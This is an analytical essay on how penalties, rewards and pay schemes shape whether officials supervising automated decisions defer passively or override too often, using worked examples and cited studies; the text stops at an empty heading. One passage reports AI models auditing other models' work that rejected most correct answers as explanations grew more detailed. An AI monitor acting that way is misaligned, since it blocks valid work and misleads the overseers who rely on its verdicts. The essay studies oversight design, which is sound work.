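# Incentives for officials who supervise automated decisions: avoiding both passive deference and excessive overriding

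## Two ways of failing at supervising an automated system

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person monitor what a computer system decides or recommends and intervene when it goes wrong. Public bodies rely on it in welfare, policing and many other fields where software now sorts cases that officials used to sort alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitoring and intervening as a deliberate activity and judges its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Training and a well-designed screen help officials do this well, but officials also respond to what their managers count and who takes the blame when a case goes wrong. These incentives can push an official to defer passively to the system or to override it too often, and a rule that corrects one of these failures often causes the other.

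A benefits agency might use software that reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. An official sees the recommendation next to the file. She can let it through, hold it until more evidence arrives, pass it to a senior colleague, or replace it with her own decision. An overseer is an official who supervises an automated system and has the authority to change or stop what it does. An intervention is any act by which she changes, delays, escalates or stops an output, and an override is an intervention that replaces the output with her own decision. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses a very similar setting and describes claims that need human review, such as those involving undocumented hardship or income records that conflict with the income the claimant declared.

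Each claim has four possible outcomes. If the software is right and the official accepts its output, the claimant gets the correct answer, but her review has no visible benefit. If the software is wrong and she overrides it, she has done what the agency appointed her to do. Accepting a wrong output is a missed error, and replacing a right one with a worse decision is a wrongful override.

The last two results, missed errors and wrongful overrides, cause the harm. An official who learns nothing more about the files can miss fewer errors only by overriding more often, which also means more wrongful overrides. She can reduce both at once only by checking the files better.

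Passive deference means accepting outputs without the checking that would have revealed their errors. Overcorrection means overriding so readily that the official does more harm by changing correct outputs than good by catching errors. Her override rate, the share of all outputs that she overrides, rightly or wrongly, is not enough to identify either failure. Suppose the software is wrong in one claim out of a thousand. A careful official will accept about 999 of them, and so will a colleague who clicks "accept" without opening a file. The careful official is justified in relying on the system, and the two would differ only on the claim it got wrong. A missed error is not always a sign of passive deference either, because no official could catch a forged payslip that the available checks cannot expose.

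Likewise, a high override rate does not by itself show that officials override too much. If the software decides 3,000 of 10,000 claims wrongly, a team that overrides 2,700 of the 10,000 decisions, 2,400 of them correctly, has an override rate of 27% and is doing its job well.

### Four teams and 10,000 claims

In an invented example, the agency's software handles 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. Each missed error does 10 units of harm, and each wrongful override does 3. Claims can only be granted or refused, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right one and does no harm. The example leaves out the officials' time. With no supervision, the 300 errors stand and do 3,000 units of harm.

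| Team | Overrides | Rightful | Wrongful | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 240 | 2,520 |
| B | 900 | 240 | 660 | 60 | 2,580 |
| C | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| D | 300 | 9 | 291 | 291 | 3,783 |

Team A rarely overrides the system. Its overrides are right 60% of the time, which would look respectable in an appraisal, but it leaves 240 errors uncorrected. Team C found 200 errors in the same claims, so Team A could have found at least 140 of the errors it missed. If both teams had the same files and the same time, Team A's failure is passive deference.

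Team B catches the most errors but loses most of the benefit by spoiling 660 correct outputs. Its total is within 60 of Team A's, although the two teams behave very differently. Team B still beats no supervision by 420, but a comparison with Team C shows that it overcorrects. Team B makes 600 more overrides than Team C. They catch 40 more errors, a gain of 400, and spoil 560 more correct outputs, a loss of 1,680. The chance that one of these additional overrides corrects an error is far below the 3 in 13 needed to break even at these values.

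Teams C and D both override 3% of outputs, the same as the software's error rate. An auditor who saw only the override rate would rate the teams equal and might be reassured that it matched the error rate. But Team D chose the 300 claims it overrode at random. It corrected nine errors, as expected by chance, and left the agency 783 worse off than if it had overridden nothing. Team D failed in both ways, since it accepted 9,700 outputs without checking them and spoiled 291 correct ones.

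A real agency seldom knows which 300 outputs are wrong, so the number of overrides is the only column in the table it can always fill in.

### What officials and other professionals do

Much passive deference comes from what psychologists call automation bias, in which people defer unduly to an automated system and disregard contradictory information or do not search for it thoroughly. The early evidence came mostly from aviation and healthcare. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for automation bias in public administration. They also looked for what they call selective adherence, which is following advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

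The study consisted of three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens in early 2020 and one with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance with a stated accuracy of 95%. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the others read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two inputs always conflicted.

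Few people followed the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. Across the two citizen experiments, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). Selective adherence appeared only in the second experiment, where 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, 0.08 on a two-sided one), and the civil servants followed the low score more often when the teacher had a Dutch surname.

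The civil servants answered weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had flagged claims for scrutiny with a learning algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria, and had wrongly accused families of fraud. A third of the civil servants brought up the case themselves. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer statistically significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore read the result as a reaction to the scandal rather than a settled distrust of machines, which seems right.

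The experiments are weaker evidence against passive deference than they look. Participants saw the contrary evidence on the screen beside the score, but passive deference is largely a failure to look for such evidence. The experiments also can't show overcorrection, because the teachers were invented and had no actual future performance to compare with the decision. The scandal itself is less reassuring. Tax staff checked the flagged claims by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both their individual investigations and the automated selection were discriminatory. It is hard to tell from outside whether the staff deferred to the algorithm or shared its bias.

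The EDPS describes police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the score. Their reliance may have been justified, because the case does not show whether the scores were wrong. The EDPS also cites a 2023 study in which the errors were known. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

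The best-measured case of the opposite failure comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. They were not public officials, but they worked in fields where people choose among applicants. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had actually done on a mental arithmetic test or in repaying borrowed money. One group decided alone, another received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest received recommendations from a "fair"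 AI that ignored both.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time than they did by making their own choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. It is close to overcorrection, and the study measures the earnings lost to it. The study probably overstates that loss, because the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the professionals judged, which made the advice better than an agency could expect in daily use.

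Yet the professionals also let the AI's faults through. Without AI advice, they favoured women. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women, and they followed it just as often as others followed the fair one. So they rejected much useful advice but were still influenced by harmful advice. Like Team D, though to a lesser degree, they erred more in which recommendations they overrode than in how often they overrode them.

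Field data on officials who override are scarcer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which in 2011 made risk scores mandatory in pretrial detention decisions. Releases rose immediately, then returned most of the way to their earlier level within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar one for a white defendant, a disparity that the overall override rate would not have shown.

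### The legal duty and the agency's levers

Legislators have mostly focused on passive deference. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making stresses human discretion (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits in this class, so the benefits agency's software is high-risk. Under the Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, decide not to use it in a given case, and remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The Act's oversight rules do not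 bind the agency yet. In 2026 the EU moved their starting date for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities whose systems are already in service when the rules start to apply have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, the organisations that develop the systems, and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. How an agency treats its own staff is surely part of that context.

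Sterz and colleagues discuss both over-reliance and the overriding of accurate outputs. They hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A law can require an override button and training can supply knowledge, but intentions are harder to legislate for. The EDPS observes that an official may leave a doubtful output alone because she fears the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

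An agency can influence how officials supervise through its accountability rules, which determine who an official must explain a decision to and whether she answers for the result or for how she reached it. It can list situations in which she has to intervene, such as every claim where the declared income conflicts with the tax record. It also chooses performance indicators, and an official measured on claims closed per day will learn something different from one measured on errors caught. Officials are also influenced by liability rules, which determine who pays compensation or faces discipline when a decision does harm.

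Each of these levers affects both missed errors and wrongful overrides. Suppose the agency disciplines the members of Team A for every error they let stand but never checks whether they override correct outputs. Their safest course is then to override whenever they have any doubt. Team A may soon behave like Team B, raising the cost from 2,520 to 2,580.

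## When an override is justified, and how personal rewards and penalties shift the decision

An official usually only suspects that an output is wrong, and must decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to justify an override. That depends on how likely the error is and how much harm would come from overriding a correct output or accepting a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, given everything she has seen in the file. Let M be the cost of a missed error and F the cost of a wrongful override. Accepting the output does harm only if it is wrong, so the expected cost is p × M. Overriding does harm only if the output is right, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. She should override when

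p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

An official's intervention threshold is how likely an error must seem before she overrides an output. Expected harm is lowest when this threshold is F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a wrongful override and M is the harm from a missed error. At the benefits agency, F = 3 and M = 10, so the threshold is 3/13, or 23%. An official there should therefore override some outputs that are probably right. If the chance of error is 30%, an override will be wrongful seven times out of ten, but its expected harm is 2.1, compared with 3.0 for letting the output stand.

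The threshold also determines how much evidence she needs. The agency's software gets 3% of claims wrong, so before she opens a file the odds of an error are 3 to 97. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right. Her 23% threshold corresponds to odds of about 3 to 10, so she needs a ratio of 0.3 ÷ (3/97), or about 9.7. If a conflict between declared income and the tax record turns up in 60% of wrongly decided claims and 5% of correctly decided ones, its ratio is 12, which raises the chance of error to 27% and justifies an override. If a missing signature is only twice as common among wrong outputs, it raises the chance to about 6%, and she should let the output stand.

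### When the official's own costs differ from the public's

Claimants and taxpayers bear the costs of 3 and 10. The official faces penalties of her own, such as a reprimand or a complaint that names her. If she minimises her own expected penalty, she uses the same formula with her penalties in place of 3 and 10.

Suppose the official's penalty is 10 for a wrongful override, because the decision was hers alone, and 1 for a missed error, because she can put part of the blame on the machine. Her threshold is then 10/11, or 91%, and the evidence must be about 323 times likelier if the output is wrong than if it is right. The conflicting tax record, with its ratio of 12, is far too weak to justify an override. She also has little reason to look for it, since hardly anything she might find would change her decision. Passive deference is therefore in her interest even if she knows that the software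 makes mistakes.

Then a newspaper reports that the agency has wrongly refused hundreds of families, and managers reverse the penalties. Her penalty is now 1 for a wrongful override and 20 for a missed error. Her threshold for overriding drops to 1/21, or about 5%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.6 is enough to reach it. For her, the missing signature now justifies an override, even though neither the software's accuracy nor her ability to spot its errors has changed.

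Both schemes give the official the wrong threshold because their penalties are not in the same ratio as the social costs. Personal penalties should match that ratio, but they can be any size because only the ratio enters the formula. Penalties of 3 and 10 would give her the right threshold, and so would 0.3 and 1, or 30 and 100.

An agency has to apply this principle to the penalties officials can expect, which may differ from those in the rulebook. If it discovers half of all missed errors but only one wrongful override in twenty, nominal penalties of 10 and 3 become expected penalties of 5 and 0.15. The official's threshold for overriding then falls to 2.9%, just below the software's error rate, so her best strategy would be to override every claim unread. Raising the penalty for a discovered wrongful override to 30 would restore the 10-to-3 ratio between expected penalties, but many people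 would think it harsh to punish the lesser harm three times as heavily.

Rewards enter the same calculation as penalties. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the formula to people who check AI-assisted work, adds the value of catching an error to the cost of missing one, and the value of leaving a correct statement alone to the cost of changing it. An official who faces penalties of 3 for a wrongful override and 1 for a missed error has a threshold of 75%. A credit of 9 for each error she catches lowers the threshold to 23%, as would raising the penalty for a missed error from 1 to 10.

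The size of the penalties, not just their ratio, matters once overriding takes extra work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own, and shows that she may rationally accept the AI's answer even when her own is more likely to be right, because the gain is not worth the effort. If each override takes the official 2 units of work, penalties of 3 and 10 produce a threshold of 5/13, or 38%. Penalties of 30 and 100 bring it back to about 25%. With penalties of 0.3 and 1, the official would never override.

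### Sensitivity and the response criterion

An official who overrides more often may have become better at recognising errors, or just more willing to act. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people and instruments distinguish rare events from similar ordinary ones, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight, arguing that oversight cannot reduce risk unless people reliably detect errors. They define sensitivity as how well people detect errors, and response bias as their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

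In the basic model, each file arouses some suspicion in the official. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than correct ones, but the bell curves showing suspicion for the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, she cannot tell errors from correct outputs, as was true of Team D when it picked claims at random. Her response criterion is the level of suspicion above which she overrides. The best criterion is the level at which the evidence just reaches the likelihood ratio calculated above.

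Penalties move the criterion because they change what each mistake costs the official. They cannot by themselves raise sensitivity, because they give her no information about the file. Raising it requires more information, skill or effort. The table applies the model to 10,000 claims, 300 of them wrong, with the same social costs as before. It assumes that she minimises her own costs and that overriding takes no extra work.

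| Her own cost of a wrongful override : a missed error | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 2 | 91% | 9 | 0 | 2,910 |
| 3 : 10 | 2 | 23% | 134 | 158 | 2,134 |
| 1 : 20 | 2 | 5% | 233 | 1,042 | 3,796 |
| 3 : 10 | 3 | 23% | 231 | 116 | 1,038 |

Without any supervision, the cost would be 3,000. Under the first scheme, the official barely reduces that cost, and after the scandal she raises it considerably above 3,000. The official with a sensitivity of 3 and proportionate penalties catches almost as many errors as the frightened official and wrongly overrides about a ninth as many correct outputs. Even with the best threshold, an official with a sensitivity of 2 misses 166 errors.

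The law can also shift the criterion. *Automation bias in the AI Act* observes that the Act's aim of reducing risk may fit better with overseers who correct too much than with those who correct too little, which could give providers a reason to design systems that encourage overcorrection. Some lean toward overriding is justified when a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrongful override, which is why the threshold is 23% rather than 50%. The third row of the table shows how much harm results from leaning further.

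Professional tennis offers unusually clear field evidence that personal penalties shift the criterion officials use. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check where the ball had landed. The machine reviewed the humans, the reverse of the benefits agency's arrangement, but the officials faced a similar choice between two errors. Reversing a mistaken "in" call usually settled the point, but a mistaken "out" call had already stopped play. The umpire then had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players could dispute that decision too. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares the initial calls in 109 men's matches before challenges were introduced with those in 589 matches afterward.

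After tennis tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye review, officials shifted towards mistakenly calling balls "in", which is less awkward than mistakenly calling them "out". For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials had moved towards the mistake that was more likely to be exposed. Apparently they minded arguments over their calls more than being corrected. However, tournaments were not randomly assigned to use review. When Almog and colleagues compared only events played both with and without it, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically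 significant.

Other experiments show that sensitivity and the criterion can change separately even when penalties stay the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence before saying yes, but their sensitivity and overall accuracy were no different. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but much the same criterion as everyone else, so training may not correct a badly placed criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a more extreme case among AI models that audit other models' work. As the accounts of how the work had been done grew more detailed, the share of correct answers rejected by the most susceptible auditor rose from 58% to 96%. The auditors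 as a group caught at least 99% of errors throughout, so counting only the errors caught would not have revealed the change.

Raising sensitivity is harder than moving the criterion, and extra effort does not always achieve it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight. It recommends that systems provide cues such as indicators of uncertainty. Rereading a file helps an official little if nothing in it distinguishes a wrong output from a right one.

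### How much of the outcome is the official's

The agency may also be asking the official to answer for decisions she hardly influences. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, her actual influence on the outcome. They measure the second with entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. In the simplest case,

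responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the system's output, Z is the final decision, H(Z) is the uncertainty about that decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the output. The result is 0 if the official always follows the system and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its outputs.

Suppose the benefits software recommends granting half of all claims and refusing the rest, and she overrides 3% of each type of recommendation. Her responsibility is about 19% whether she chooses those overrides carefully or at random, because the formula measures the amount of her influence, not the quality of that influence. An agency would therefore be mistaken to treat a high figure as a sign of good oversight.

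The model is mainly useful for showing how large a share of responsibility a rational official would take. Douer and Meyer calculate that her share is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is and its designers weighed the two errors as she does. If the system is three times as sensitive, the figure is below 10%, but it rises to between 40% and 50% when her criterion is more than ten times stricter or looser than the system's. She relies less on the better detector because its designers weighed the errors differently. This is another reason for the agency to keep penalties proportionate, since a badly skewed scheme can make good software less useful to her. The calculations assume that she is perfectly rational, knows the system's abilities and works in stable conditions.

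In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on students in Tel Aviv. Sixty of them played factory inspectors who judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green light. They lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a sound one, and earned one for a correct answer. The system's criterion for classifying items suited those payoffs.

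Most groups took roughly the share the model predicted. The exception was the group with poor sensitivity (d′ = 1) and an accurate system (d′ = 2.3), which took 46% when its best share was 12%. The combined sensitivity of group and system was 2.0, lower than the system's alone, so the group would have done better to follow the light every time. In a second experiment, 30 students worked with an equally sensitive system that called 65% of sound items defective because its designers had supposedly feared missed defects far more than false alarms. The students' share rose to 85%, against a prediction of 73%, so they did notice that the designers' priorities differed from their own.

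The first result suggests that well-chosen penalties may not be enough. The students overestimated themselves even though the payoffs matched the system's and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. A benefits official may wait months for such feedback or never receive it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a model of advice-taking. In that model, leaning towards accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt when the human is more accurate.

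Douer and Meyer also offer a way to judge one past decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they rate an action by how close its expected value came to that of the best available action, given what the person knew at the time. The best action scores 1. If the chance of error was 25%, accepting the output had an expected cost of 2.5 and overriding it 2.25, so an official who accepted it scores 0.78 even if the output later proves wrong. Unlike the threshold, this score depends on the units. If the agency expressed the same harms in numbers ten times as large, the same official would score 0.08. The agency would therefore have to fix the scale before anything went wrong.

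### Delay, unequal harm and mistaken beliefs

The basic rule covers only accepting and overriding, but an official can often hold the output while she finds out more. Suppose holding causes a loss of 1 and always reveals the right answer. With F = 3 and M = 10, she should accept the output if the chance of error is below 10%, hold it between 10% and 67%, and override it above that. If holding causes a loss of more than 2.3, it is never the best choice.

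Holding matters most when a missed error is irreversible. If a wrongful refusal would lead to an eviction, M might be 100, and the threshold would be 2.9%. Since the software is wrong 3% of the time, under the formula the official would override every such refusal without reading it. A hold, which counts as 1 on the same scale, is better for any chance of error between 1% and 67%, so she should check each of these claims before the refusal takes effect. But waiting also harms a claimant who can't buy food, and if nobody counts delay against the official, she can hold every doubtful file and never appear to make a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats holding work back as a false alarm when no written rule has been broken, and recommends raising the matter with the person whose decision it is.

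Harm also depends on who suffers the mistake, but so far every missed error has counted as 10 units of harm and every wrongful override as 3. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 10 units of harm and a wrongful grant does 3. When the software recommends refusal, the threshold for overriding it is still 23%. When it recommends granting the claim, the threshold rises to 10/13, or 77%, because a wrongful override might now leave someone without money. If the agency sets one penalty for all missed errors and another for all wrongful overrides, the penalties will be wrong for one of the two kinds of recommendation. It would do better to set one penalty for wrongful refusals and another for wrongful grants, whether the official followed the software or overrode it.

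The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for overriding refusals to claimants with no savings, because a mistaken refusal harms them more, but it does not support the racial disparity in the Kentucky judges' overrides. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which differences between people may change the threshold. Langer and colleagues similarly argue that one must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well overseers detect unfair outputs.

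Even with the right penalties, officials will override too often or too rarely if they misjudge how often the software errs. An official who believes it errs in 10% of claims will override on evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. She thinks the output then has a 23% chance of being wrong, but the true chance is about 8%. A colleague who believes the error rate is 0.5% will not override until the true chance reaches 65%.

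*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates such mistaken beliefs from a failure to act well on accurate ones, because the remedies differ. Telling people how accurate the system has been may correct the belief, whereas better incentives may help someone who knows the figure but isn't motivated to use it. The paper also divides the value an overseer loses into two parts. One comes from following the system too often or too rarely, which corresponds roughly to a misplaced criterion. The other comes from following it in the wrong cases, which corresponds roughly to poor sensitivity.

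An agency that confuses the causes can appear to succeed for a while. With penalties of 1 and 20, the official who believes the error rate is 0.5% would demand a ratio of about 10, almost exactly what the social costs require. Once she learned the true rate, she would demand only 1.6 under the same penalties and would start to override too often.

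## Why careful checking is hard to reward when the system is rarely wrong

Proportionate penalties give an official the right threshold for overriding, but she can't use it until she has read the file. Reading takes effort, and her managers usually can't see how much she puts in. They can see whether the final decision was right, but that is weak evidence of her effort when the software is rarely wrong.

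As an AI system becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay people more to keep checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's journal, a rational employer may then hold back the better AI, let it run and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It may do so even when careful people and good AI would together produce the best results.

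### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Suppose the software is wrong with probability p, and the official chooses how much effort e, from 0 to 1, to put into each file. If the software makes an error, she finds and corrects it with probability e, and she never changes a correct output to a wrong one. Making up for her effort would take e²/2 in pay, so each extra bit of care requires more pay than the last. The final decision is wrong only if the software errs and she misses the error, which happens with probability p(1 − e).

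The agency pays her R for every correct decision. Her expected gain from each file is

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the official's expected pay at the rate pR and her costs at the rate e, so she stops adding effort when e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the agency must set R at 0.5/p.

| Software's error rate | Reward per correct decision | Expected pay with no effort | Expected pay with effort 0.5 | Errors she catches in 10,000 files |
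|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 | 5 |

In every row, her effort earns her only 0.25 more per file. The agency pays her the rest of the money for the software's correct answers. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would spend almost a million units for each error she caught.

This problem matters because even software this reliable can need checking. Suppose a missed error does 500 units of harm, perhaps because a family loses its home. At an error rate of 0.1%, an effort of 0.5 prevents 0.25 units of expected harm per file and costs the official 0.125. The checking is worth doing, but the agency would have to pay her 499.75 per file to get her to do it. If a missed error did only 10 units of harm, as in the earlier examples, the same effort would prevent just 0.005 units, and the agency would be right to let her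 check less.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the problem extends well beyond this example. The paper assumes that each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and catches no more errors, and that full effort catches every error. Payments can't be negative. The official knows the payment rule and the software's error rate, and she chooses the effort level that suits her best. The agency may use any rule that depends only on which of her final outputs are correct, as long as more correct outputs never reduce her pay. Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and comparisons with colleagues' answers.

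If her pay is a linear function of the number of correct outputs and she is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payoff, the expected payment must be at least

C / p

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort the agency wants. For nonlinear rules and officials who dislike risk, the bound is

μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

where μ is the utility she gets from money and μ⁻¹ converts utility back into money. For a risk-neutral official, this is just C × log(1/p). It grows without limit as p falls towards zero, but far more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate drops from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and the logarithm only triples.

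The general bound assumes that a single payment rule must sustain effort at every possible error rate. An agency that knows the rate can design a rule for that rate alone. At 0.1%, it could pay a bonus of 824 for each run of 1,000 decisions without an error, and nothing for any other run. The official in the simple case would again choose an effort of 0.5, and her expected pay would be about 0.50 per file. However, the agency would need to establish the right answer in all 1,000 cases, and the official would lose the whole bonus 39% of the time despite working as hard as the agency wanted.

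The ban on negative payments also matters. A fine of 500 for each missed error would give the official the same reason to check as a reward of 500 for each correct decision, and at an error rate of 0.1% it would cost her only 0.25 per file on average. But few agencies could impose such a fine, and an official who made exactly the effort asked of her would still sometimes have to pay it, because at an effort of 0.5 she misses half the errors.

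Effort may well collapse suddenly as the software improves, rather than decline smoothly as it does in the simple case. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and verify the result, or hand it over and accept the result unchecked. Tiny differences in how well workers verify can lead to sharply different choices, even when everyone is rational and free of bias. A fixed cost of opening a file has a similar effect in the benefits example. If opening a file costs the official 0.1 and she earns 5 per correct decision, she puts in an effort of 0.5 when the software is wrong 10% of the time. When the error rate falls to 8%, checking would gain her only 0.08 before the cost of opening the file, so she stops opening files altogether, with no gradual decline to warn her managers.

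Some experimental evidence suggests that people do reduce their effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, so they checked less without making good use of its advice.

### Paying for seeded errors

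An agency can encourage careful checking of a system that is rarely wrong by rewarding overseers for catching seeded errors, rather than for accuracy on ordinary cases. Seeded errors are known mistakes that the agency mixes in with those cases as a test. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give a wrong output in a small, random share of cases and paying the overseer a bonus for each one they correct.

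Suppose 5% of the official's files contain seeded errors and she earns a bonus of 10 for each one she catches. In the simple case, more effort raises her expected bonus at the rate 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she chooses an effort of 0.5. Because she can't tell which files contain seeded errors, she checks them all with the same care and catches half of the real errors too. Her effort and her expected bonus of 0.25 per file stay the same whether the software is wrong in one claim out of ten or one out of a thousand.

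The agency has some choice over how many files to seed and how large a bonus to pay. Seeding 1% of files and paying a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort and the same expected bonus, while wasting less of the official's time on false cases. But her pay would depend more on luck, which a cautious official would dislike.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers. The data were real, including an American survey about the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, but a formula determined how hard each worker tried and which errors it corrected. The scheme aimed to estimate averages and other statistics from a limited budget for human labels. Their method, which also chose which cases to send to people, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision on the survey, and about 70% less on a set of protein data. It still beat the alternatives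 when the simulated workers responded between a quarter and three-quarters as strongly as the payment formula assumed. The savings depend on people responding to the bonus roughly as the formula predicts, and the simulations could not test whether they would.

### When flagging everything pays

The model also leaves out wrongful overrides. That may be reasonable when a correction takes work, such as redrawing a box around an object in a photograph. The omission is a mistake when the official can only accept or override a decision, because she can then correct a wrongly refused claim by granting it without reading it.

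If 5% of files contain seeded errors and each catch earns a bonus of 10, an official who overrides every file collects every bonus and earns an average of 0.5 per file with no effort. One who checks with an effort of 0.5 earns 0.25 per file, which leaves a net gain of 0.125 after subtracting 0.125 for her effort. When only catches earn a bonus, the net gain from overriding everything is therefore four times the net gain from checking.

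The agency needs a penalty, f, for overriding clean cases. If we treat the 95% of files without a seed as clean, overriding everything earns 0.05 × 10 − 0.95f. Careful checking becomes the better choice once f exceeds about 0.39, and overriding everything becomes worse than doing nothing once f exceeds 0.05 × 10 / 0.95, or about 0.53.

A penalty just large enough to stop blanket overriding is still too small to produce good decisions. With a penalty of 0.53, she would gain by overriding almost any file that looked slightly more suspicious than average. The social costs of 3 and 10 justify an override only when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 9.7. Matching those costs with a penalty of 3 and a bonus of 10 would still leave the penalty too low, because the seeds make errors more common in her files than in the software's real work. If the software gets 3% of ordinary claims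 wrong and another 5% of files contain seeds that look like real errors, she would override at a ratio of only 5.5. The penalty would have to be about 5.3 to raise that ratio to 9.7.

The agency also has to know which overrides were wrongful. It can easily count how many planted errors an official catches, but it doesn't already know which of the other cases are correct. If a reviewer examined one override in ten, the penalty for each wrongful override found would have to be 53. A gentler solution is to mix in claims that the agency has already confirmed as correct, and to test the official on these as well as the planted errors.

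### False threats at airport checkpoints

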